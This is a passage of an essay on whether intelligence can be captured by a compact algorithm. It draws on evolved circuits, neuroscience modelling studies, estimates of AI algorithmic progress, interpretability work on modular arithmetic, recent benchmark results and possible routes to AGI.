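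An engineer would normally solve this problem by timing the input with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible. By about generation 4,100, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 for the other.

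To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze them at constant values and checked whether the circuit still worked. Only 32 were necessary, and a few of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of those few still severely damaged the circuit's performance, perhaps because it influenced its neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields. The cells also weren't working as on-off switches, so a standard logic diagram left out much of what they did. When researchers later simulated the circuit digitally and rebuilt it from separate chips, neither version worked. The researchers could explain how most of the circuit turned some tiny effect into a clean output, but not what the effect was.

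If brains are like this, someone could have a perfect wiring diagram and a sensible account of what each neuron does, and still miss something essential. But Thompson evolved his circuits on one corner of one chip, at temperatures that varied by about 10 °C. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. A brain's design has to work in every animal that inherits it, although no two animals grow exactly the same cells. Natural selection should therefore remove designs that depend on accidents of one brain, but it wouldn't remove designs that depend on side effects all neurons share, such as the electromagnetic fields that Hales wants to reproduce.

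### A microprocessor as a test animal

Thompson's circuit was hard to analyse because nobody had designed it. Analysis can also fail on a circuit that people did design. Jonas and Kording (2017) found this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, when they applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early games consoles. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. That was enough to simulate the chip exactly, so Jonas and Kording could record or disable any transistor while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

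Engineers know how the chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out with circuits such as adders, and stores the result. The adders are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this account the standard methods would recover.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
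| Destroying one transistor at a time | 1,560 that every game needed, and some that only one game needed | No transistor specialises in a game; each helps with simple operations such as addition |
| Matching activity to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with strong preferences | Those transistors have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
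| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some true influences between parts of the chip | Other influences, including one from the accumulator, which holds results, back to the registers |
| Reducing all activity to a few shared patterns | The clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip processes an instruction |

Jonas and Kording accept that a brain differs from a processor in many ways, and that their choice of tasks made their analysis harder. Starting a game involves many operations at once, so destroying transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one sum. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, since it is hard to find a behaviour that uses only one kind of computation.

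These methods also missed the procedure that the 6502 follows, so their failure to find one in the cortex is poor evidence that the cortex has none. The study also shows the difference between copying a system and understanding it. The wiring map made an exact copy possible because engineers already knew what a transistor does with its inputs, and researchers lack that knowledge for neurons.

### The fly and the worm

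One way to find out how much that missing piece matters is to guess it crudely and see what goes wrong. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the brain of a fruit fly from its wiring map, with about 127,400 neurons and 50 million connections. They treated every neuron as the same simple device:

change in voltage per millisecond = (input − (voltage − resting voltage)) ÷ 20

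The voltage leaks back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts. If incoming signals raise it to −45, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A spike raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and the direction depends on which chemical the first neuron appears to release. The researchers had to adjust only one number themselves, the size of the voltage change from one synapse.

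They then activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar. A motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, responded in every run. When they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it responded in only one run out of 100, so the result depended on the real wiring.

For a harder test, the researchers used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of those also made the fly lift it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92, because only 14 types had any effect. Of all 164 predictions the team tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without this experiment.

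Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Other researchers had suggested that one group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating concentrated sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so the model can't show what happens when one neuron quiets another that is normally active. It also failed for a type of neuron that seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can act beyond the synapse. The tests covered feeding and grooming, where signals take a fairly short route from the senses to the muscles. No connection in the model changes with experience, so its success doesn't show how much detail a learning rule needs.

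The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their wiring in 1986, but it is still hard to simulate. Shiu and colleagues cite recent measurements in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spreads between the worm's neurons, partly because the neurons also signal outside their synapses. Most of them also don't normally fire the all-or-nothing spikes that the fly model assumes. By the end of 2024, modellers had reproduced parts of the worm's behaviour, such as crawling towards food, but no published model could predict in general what a living worm would do.

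Nobody has shown that the fly model could predict everything a fly does, so the fly, like the worm, can't be called solved yet. The fly researchers chose two circuits that biologists already knew well, and mostly asked which neurons would become active.

### Where neuroscientists disagree

In 2019 Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy interviewed neuroscientists and others about how much computing power would be enough to match the human brain's abilities. To answer, they had to judge which details of the brain a computer could leave out.

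Anthony Zador, who argued that the genome must store rules for wiring, would leave out much of the neural detail. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Anthony Zador, September 12, 2019* (2019) records his view that simple neurons much like those in the fly model are good enough. He thinks the timing of spikes matters, but not exactly how a cell produces them. He had spent much of his doctorate on the idea that computation in dendrites is the main difference between brains and artificial networks, and had concluded that a handful of artificial neurons could make up for that difference. That is far fewer than 600, but he was talking about what a neuron contributes to the brain's work, not about predicting each spike to the millisecond.

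Zador compares the problem to building a car using an existing one as a template. You would copy the engine and wheels but not the thread count on the bolts, although you would need exactly the right bolt to repair the original.

De Schutter says neuroscientists can't yet set any limit on the level of detail that might matter, and that many common simplifications are just habits. For example, only about 20% of the spikes that reach a synapse cause it to release its chemical signal. A modeller could treat each release as a random event with that probability, unless the brain adjusts the probability in some useful way, and nobody knows whether it does. He also argues that evolution favours parts with several overlapping functions, because a mutation that disables one part is then less likely to be fatal. If so, any account that gives a part only one function is probably incomplete.

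De Schutter said that people could probably build AI that has very little to do with how the brain works, which critics of the algorithm mindset might not expect from him. He objects to engineering as a way to understand brains, not as a way to build machines.

Konrad Kording, of the microprocessor study, thought the uncertainty was enormous, and his estimates differ by about ten orders of magnitude. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 10 spikes per second to get 10¹⁵ multiplications per second. If each neuron is more like a three-layer network that trains itself, the total rises to about 10²⁰. If the rest of the brain is as easy to imitate as much of vision has turned out to be, the computers of 2019 might already have been powerful enough. Zador used the same method that gave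 Kording 10¹⁵, but got 10¹³ because he counted only the cortex and assumed one spike per second.

Kording himself suspected that neurons are complicated. To predict when one will fire, he expected to have to divide it into hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments. He also suspected that learning adjusts ion channels, the pores that control a cell's electrical behaviour, as well as synapses. He reasoned that if the brain can signal to a synapse how to change to improve the cell's firing, the same signal would work for ion channels without requiring anything more. This would give the brain many more adjustable parts than its synapses alone. But if his reasoning is right, one rule could adjust them all, so the extra detail wouldn't require a longer rule.

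Both men were frank about why their colleagues disagree. Zador said his views rested on gut feeling and scientific taste, and that people trained as biologists tend to be keener on biological detail. Kording said people often adopt a position without much evidence if it makes their research more important.

Rosa Cao, a philosopher at Stanford, doubts that the brain has a single correct computational description. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao, August 7, 2019* (2019), she thinks many different models could each reproduce some of the brain's behaviour to within some margin of error. A modeller has to choose which inputs and outputs to reproduce, and how accurately, before asking which details matter. This would explain why one study needed a seven-layer network to model a single neuron, while another modelled a whole fly brain with one short equation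 per cell. Beniaguev and colleagues wanted to predict the timing of every spike, while Shiu and colleagues mostly wanted to know which neurons would respond.

If Cao is right, "what is the brain's algorithm?" has no answer until someone says what the algorithm is for. That is a problem for anyone who expects to discover the one program the brain is running, but less so for an engineer, who can choose a purpose. Cao thought that a model of only the processes that matter for some set of mental tasks might not need much computing power, but nobody has a reliable way to identify those processes. Engineers shield a computer's logic from the physics of its parts, whereas the brain makes use of its biochemistry, so the processes that matter aren't neatly separated from the rest. Cao warned that a great deal of effort and computing power had failed to produce a model that captured the behaviour of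 even a single *E. coli* bacterium.

### Can the useful part be separated?

Steven Byrnes accepts most of this and is still optimistic. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he expects that, in practice, nobody will ever work out how brains do some things. He cites Thompson's circuit and a group of about 30 neurons that produces rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have known for decades how those neurons connect but still can't fully explain how they work. Neurons also have many side effects that evolution could exploit. For example, Byrnes points out that a dendrite acts as a spring when pulled.

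Byrnes then argues that a complicated neural mechanism can produce a simple result. The lobster's neurons produce a regular rhythm, and a programmer who needs one can write it in a single line of code. More generally, he reasons that animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings. If a circuit is useful, there should be an understandable reason, and a programmer who knows that reason can write ordinary code that does the same thing.

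Byrnes is most confident of this for the cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform machine for predicting what will happen and choosing actions that bring reward. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct there might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others. Evolution would have kept it, even though no tidy explanation of it exists. For the same reason, he thinks the main principles of human intelligence will be far easier to understand than those of a microscopic worm with 100 neurons. Any detail of the worm might be an accident, or it might save the animal's life once every five generations. Human intelligence, by contrast, is a known set of abilities, such as conversation and invention.

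His argument works well for Thompson's circuit. The input stays high for 0.5 milliseconds at a time with the slow tone and 0.05 milliseconds with the fast one. A program with access to a clock can tell them apart by measuring how long the input stays high and comparing the result with a threshold such as 0.2 milliseconds. It needs none of the circuit's odd physics, and it keeps working when the room warms up.

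But that was easy because Thompson had specified the task himself. In the lobster, an observer can see the rhythm without knowing how the neurons produce it. Nobody has such an exact specification for the cortex. "Predict what will happen and choose what brings reward" describes many possible programs, most of which learn far too slowly to be useful. Engineers could use the abilities on Byrnes's list to recognise a successful machine, but the list doesn't specify what each part of the cortex contributes to them. To work that out, researchers have to study the mechanism, where the useful processes are mixed up with all the others.

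Byrnes also moves too quickly from "useful" to "understandable". An artificial network that recognises faces is useful, and it exploits regularities in what faces look like, but nobody can write out its learned computation as legible code. Byrnes can reply that he wants to copy the cortex's learning rule and does not need to understand what an adult has learned. That reply is fair, but it limits his claim to circuits that learn. Any circuit that evolution shaped directly may be as hard to put into words as a trained network, because evolution also keeps whatever works.

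Whether engineers can copy human intelligence as a short procedure depends on how much of it comes from the learning rule and how much from inherited structure. Byrnes relies on cortical uniformity here, and he admits that his expectation of AGI within a few decades is a gut feeling that many people with more expertise don't share. Zador thought that neuroscience was missing the brain's organising principles rather than some unknown component, but he allowed that there may be no simple principles to find, because 500 million years of evolution may have produced only a very clever wiring diagram. In that case, even if the cell's chemistry were unimportant, engineers would have to copy the diagram or find another way to get what it provides.

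## What artificial systems have shown

Zador's doubt about simple principles concerns brains, which nobody designed. AI systems allow a different test because their makers know exactly which procedures they wrote. The compact-algorithm view gains support if a few short procedures and a lot of computation have produced abilities that only people used to have, and loses support if every new ability required its own new procedure.

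### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, gave the best-known interpretation of this record in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers had made the same mistake for 70 years. They built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs, which always helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a more general method that could use faster computers overtook those programs.

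Many chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when Deep Blue won in 1997 mainly by searching deeply. The same pattern appeared in Go 20 years later, with programs that learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, programs that relied on statistics beat programs that contained facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

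Sutton agrees with the critics of the algorithm mindset that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He thinks researchers should stop looking for simple accounts of how people think about space or objects, and build in only search and learning, the methods that can discover this complexity. In the terms used here, he expects a short learning rule to produce a hopelessly complicated computation.

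His examples come mostly from tasks with a clear measure of success, and two of them are games that a computer can play against itself millions of times. "Search" and "learning" each cover an enormous number of algorithms, most of them useless. Even the vision networks he praises have some knowledge of images built in. So his history is good evidence about which kind of method wins, but it doesn't show how many good ideas a winning method needs.

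### How much progress came from better algorithms

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same result. If last year's method needed 60 units of computation and this year's needs 10, efficiency has risen sixfold.

It is hard to apply this to real systems, because developers change the method and the amount of computing at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then assumed that

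capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from extra computing, and b measures the quality of everything else in the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a recipe but differ in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from computing alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times as much computing. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold each year.

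The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of fourfold a year, the Llama 3.1 models give twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also by Ho, collects estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. His best guess is tenfold, but he describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". He points out that at tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two don't look very different as algorithms.

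In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without various well-known improvements, most of which less than doubled efficiency. Together, the improvements made the models 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

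The researchers found much larger gains when they compared two designs at different scales. An LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and its successors, has direct access to all the earlier words. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend holds up to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch to Transformers made training 352 times as efficient.

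A second change that matters more at larger scales came in 2022, when researchers corrected a mistaken rule for dividing a computing budget between a bigger network and more text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction gave another 3.7-fold gain, and that all the other improvements they included gave only a 2.6-fold gain. Together, the gains multiply to about 3,400-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this total on a logarithmic scale, where a hundredfold gain counts twice as much as a tenfold one.

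This may explain the oddity that Ho noticed, since much of the apparent algorithmic progress may come from one old invention that brings larger gains as companies spend more on computing. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of comparison can change the result. A series of ever-larger modern Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout.

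However, Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million weights, and Epoch AI criticizes them for extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, attributed about 20% of the gains to the Transformer, compared with 72% in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction.

Better data is the other main explanation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it only 3.7 times as efficient. The earliest collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. The latest draws on the whole web, and its makers trained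 a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can learn from almost anything. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable as they grow. Their measure of efficiency doesn't include this benefit. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also credits data with most of the progress, but he saw signs that algorithms had begun to matter more. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, had started to work well for language models. Millidge attributes this partly to data, because the models had already learned enough from text to get some answers right and earn a reward.

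Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training in 2019. By early 2026 a publicly available program could match it on a set of tests for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the machines. He stresses that he isn't an expert on language models and that the split is a guess.

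| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | everything except computing, in leading models |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | language models, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | known inventions over the same period |
| Patel and Han | 1.6-fold | public recipes and text, small models, 2019–2025 |
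| Byrnes | about 1.3-fold | the learning algorithm alone, since the Transformer |

The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the rate tends to fall as the definition of "algorithm" gets narrower. A critic can fairly conclude that people who expect a steady stream of clever new procedures have misread the recent past. But the Transformer was a new procedure that people wrote down, and the extra computing would have achieved far less without it.

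### Cannell and the scaling of simple algorithms

Jacob Cannell, who described the brain as a universal learning machine, claims that intelligence comes from scaling up simple algorithms, much as gliders come from the simple rules of the Game of Life. He thinks there is no hard secret to AGI and that researchers have known most of the necessary design for decades. He considers the human brain a standard primate brain that grew to about three times the usual size, with a longer childhood and, above all, access to language and culture. He thought GPT-4 was evidence for his view, because AI systems had begun to match people at about the point when their training used as much computation as a brain does.

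Gundlach and colleagues' results support part of this. A fairly simple design became far more capable as it grew, with few later changes to the learning algorithm. But the LSTM was also simple and gained much less from growing, so the choice of simple algorithm matters. One of Cannell's opponents similarly pointed out that whales and elephants have brains several times the size of ours but haven't built an industrial civilisation. Cannell replied that size alone is the wrong measure, and that an elephant's cortex has about the capacity of a great ape's.

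He would probably accept that culture complicates his claim. He says a person raised by animals would be just a smart animal, because most human intellectual power comes from what earlier generations worked out. Language models get this knowledge directly from text that people wrote. Their success therefore shows how much a short learning rule can do with the recorded thinking of millions of people, but it can't show that such a rule is enough to produce human intelligence from scratch.

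### Procedures that nobody wrote

For a few small tasks, researchers have worked out from a network's weights what procedure it learned.

The clearest example is a network that learned modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 7 + 8 = 3. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small Transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. At first the network only memorised the sums it had seen. Much later, it began to get new ones right.

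It had learned to turn addition into rotation. On an ordinary clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 8 becomes 240. Together they make 450 degrees, or one full turn and another 90, which points to 3. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

On a circle with 113 hours, neighbouring answers lie so close together that the network could easily confuse them. It therefore uses several circles at once and moves round each at a different speed, so only the correct answer lines up on all of them.

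Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by studying the weights and by testing the network with particular frequencies removed from its activity. They also found that the late improvement was less sudden than it looked. The rotation method had been growing for some time alongside the memorised answers, which the network later dropped.

Programmers trained a neural network to add using a rule for reducing errors, without programming in any trigonometry. The network learned an exact trigonometric procedure that a mathematician can check. This counts against the views that a trained network contains only loose associations and that an algorithm needs an author. But the procedure only adds, so finding it brings researchers no closer to a short description of intelligence in general.

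Multiplication on the same kind of clock seemed messier than addition, and earlier researchers concluded that networks do it by a different method that is harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the tool those researchers used, which suits addition. A tool that suits multiplication reveals a tidy procedure in which the network converts multiplication into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

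On a clock with seven hours, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is the second power and 6 is the third. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents, 2 and 3, and look up the fifth power, which is 5. This is correct because 2 times 6 is 12, which is 7 more than 5. As with Jonas and Kording's microprocessor, the usual tools had failed to detect a procedure that was there.

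Networks that learn the same task don't always learn the same method. Changing the training settings can produce different circuits for modular addition, and some kinds of network use many more frequencies than others. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract procedure common to all of them. In Marr's terms, whether two networks run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed our description is.

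Large language models do something similar with ordinary sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three such models represent a number as a point on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The point's position around the helix encodes where the number falls in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits, and its position along the helix encodes the number's size. The models combine the points for two numbers into the point for their sum, and later layers convert that point into the answer.

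This procedure is probably only part of what the models do. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that receive a three-digit number as a single symbol. Other researchers have found "heuristic neurons", which respond to simple patterns in a sum and together push the model towards an answer. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether a model uses the same neurons when the sum appears as symbols, as a story or as computer code. It notes that one circuit previously identified for plain sums failed to explain the story and code versions. A language model may well contain thousands of partial procedures like these, which nobody has catalogued.

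These results also show why a machine's success at a task is weak evidence about how people do it. Most people add 36 and 59 using memorised facts and a carried 1, not by rotating a helix. Even artificial systems can look more alike than they are. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds wave-like patterns in the number representations of many different language models, but only some models arrange these patterns so that a simple readout can tell the numbers apart. An artificial network and a patch of cortex may likewise respond to numbers in similar ways but compute with them differently.

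### Novel problems and research mathematics

Many critics have named things that neural networks would never do. Levine, in *Cargo Cult AI*, written in the GPT-4 era, argued that a network's predictions apply only to situations like those in its training data. A network trained on Tycho Brahe's tables would predict where the known planets will be, but it would never ask why they move as they do. Levine saw good reason to think that such models would never reason scientifically without "new algorithmic paradigms", and so still expected the solution to be an algorithm.

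ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly direct test of whether a system can handle the unfamiliar. It uses small interactive games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and how to win from their own moves. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of about 0.5% by a leading AI model. By July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*. In September, the foundation reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

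The same model earned both scores, but with different harnesses, the software that shows the model the game, keeps track of what has happened and passes on its moves. For the lower score, the foundation used a standard harness that doesn't favour any company, so this is the figure to compare with other models' scores. For the higher score, it used features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the text the model has in front of it as it works. A long game produces a lot of text, so it matters what the software keeps. Astra could work out nearly everything the games required with OpenAI's record-keeping but lost more than a third of the points without it, whereas people need no custom software to remember what they have just tried.

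Jaeger's argument about living things implies that algorithms will always do badly when nobody has defined the problem. Either score is evidence against that prediction. He could reasonably reply that a game with a handful of possible moves is still a small world. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, and the scores don't show how much that helped. The ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

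The change was just as fast in mathematics. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found errors in many FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set with 43 problems in this tier. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% on that set. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to show differences between the best models. The two scores come from slightly different tests, but the corrections can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

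Someone had already chosen these problems and knew the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI went further and published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it hasn't released, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of shapes. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. For those, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians outside the company have had almost no time to read the manuscripts, so it is too early to treat the whole collection as established.

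If even a modest share of the manuscripts are correct, a computer can do much of what people mean by mathematical insight. That wouldn't refute Penrose's argument about an ideal mathematician, but the argument would lose much of its intuitive appeal, because such insight would no longer seem unique to human minds. The manuscripts are a weaker test of Kirkpatrick's claim, because proofs within accepted mathematics don't require choosing new axioms.

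Levine may have been partly right that something new was needed. The best systems are still neural networks, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train them to reason at length on problems whose answers software can check. This training method is a short procedure that people wrote, and whether to call it a new paradigm or an old method applied to a better starting model is largely a question of labels.

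### Data, memory and open-ended research

The best evidence that these systems don't learn as people do is the amount of data they need. Levine says an average child may hear 45 million words by age five. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, learned from 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Levine puts the gap at 3,000-fold, but that figure counts the text again for each of BERT's 40 passes through it. Counting the text once gives a gap of about 73-fold.

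The gap has grown since then. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than 6,000 times the child's total, and Patel and Han put the figure for modern systems at hundreds of trillions. A hundred trillion is over two million times what the child hears.

The comparison is unfair to the machines in some ways. A child also sees, touches and moves, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. No child learns dozens of languages, contract law and organic chemistry by age five. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of millions. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that AI systems have become much better at learning from a given amount of data over the last few years. He suspects that developers have mostly given them more varied and better data.

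People's ability to learn from so little has two main explanations. The brain may have a better learning rule, in which case AI researchers still have an important algorithm to find and the algorithm mindset is partly justified. Or people may inherit so much useful structure that even an ordinary learning rule works quickly, as Zador's view suggests. The record of AI doesn't show which explanation is correct, because no one has built a system that learns as efficiently as a child and then examined why it works.

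AI's need for large amounts of data matters most where little data exists. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages would slow progress but not stop it.

People also keep learning all their lives, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. A new employee who learns the office filing system on Monday still knows it on Tuesday. A model can follow the same explanation while the explanation is in its context, and software can save notes for later, but the weights don't change. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much can depend on such notes. Developers can retrain the model, but that is a large, deliberate operation separate from the model's ordinary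 use.

Research is a harder test than mathematics problems with known answers, because it includes deciding what would count as a good result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

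Two cases are very few, and both models are older than Astra. Still, the failure fits how developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can yet check whether a research finding is worth having. If that explains the failure, the agents may lack useful feedback rather than some ability that algorithms can never have. Researchers could test this by training a model on expert judgements of many research projects, then giving it new questions and asking the experts who posed them to assess its answers.

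## Implications for the route to AGI and its date

If today's research agents fail at open-ended work, better feedback or a new learning rule might fix them, or it may be that no computer program could. These possibilities imply different routes to AGI, with very different dates, and they correspond to different answers to the four questions covered by the word "algorithmic".

| Route | 1. Could a computer do it? | 2. Could people find the program? | 3. Is there a short description? | 4. Is a procedure enough? |
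|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling present methods | Yes | Yes, mainly through training | Of the learning rule, but not of what it learns | Yes |
| Finding a missing algorithm | Yes | Yes, after a discovery | Of the learning rule | Yes |
| Combining many mechanisms | Yes | Yes, with long engineering | No, but the list is manageable | Yes |
| Copying a brain | Yes | They needn't, because they copy it | It doesn't matter | Yes, with enough detail |
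| Building hardware that isn't a digital computer | Perhaps not | It doesn't matter | Open | No |
| No route | Some say no | No | No | Some say no |

### Scaling present methods

On this route, developers keep using a large network and a few training methods, and supply more computing power, better data and more tasks whose answers software can check. Most of the biggest AI companies are betting on this approach. It has already come far enough that the main open question is whether AI systems can now speed up their own development.

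The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI to build AI. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a scale that combines many tests (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speedup. METR attributed most of it to AI.

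Staff who used the most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, but overall progress has sped up far less. They may overestimate how much the model helps, or researchers may spend much of their time waiting for experiments that no assistant can speed up.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warns that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

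If the acceleration is real and continues, this route gives the earliest dates, because each generation of models helps to build the next. Progress could still stall. If present methods can't learn from scarce data, or can't judge which research is worth doing, more computing might bring less and less progress. AGI would then have to wait for another route, although AI systems that are good at engineering might help people develop it too.

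### One missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes expects language models to fall short of AGI and thinks they lack the cortex's learning algorithm. In 2025 he named the scenario that worries him "brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small group finds the last missing part of that algorithm, runs the program on existing hardware, and quickly goes from a system few people have noticed to one that outperforms humans at nearly everything. He guessed that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less, which a team of 30 could do in a year.

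For this to happen, the algorithm must be short enough for a small group to finish, and existing computers must be powerful enough to run it. An almost complete version must also be much less capable than the complete one, or everybody would see it coming. I find no good evidence for that last condition in the history of machine learning.

When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from small language models, the models still learned, but less efficiently. Byrnes could answer that these were refinements to a method that already worked, and that an incomplete copy of the cortex's algorithm might not work at all.

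Dileep George has spent his career on this route. He co-founded the brain-inspired AI company Numenta with Jeff Hawkins in 2005, left to co-found another, Vicarious, in 2010, and moved to DeepMind in 2022. He compares language models to the airships of the early 1900s, when zeppelin companies were large and successful and the Wright brothers had a much worse machine that eventually overtook them. In 2017 his team at Vicarious published a vision system, partly modelled on visual cortex, that could break text CAPTCHAs after training on far fewer images than the neural networks of the time needed. This suggests that ideas from the brain can reduce the training data needed for a narrow task. No system from this route yet competes with large language models at general intellectual work.

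George and Byrnes agree about the algorithm but not about how its discovery would go. George expects gradual development, with time to notice and deal with problems. Byrnes doubts there would be enough time, so he wants researchers to work out how to give such a system safe motives before they work out exactly how it learns.

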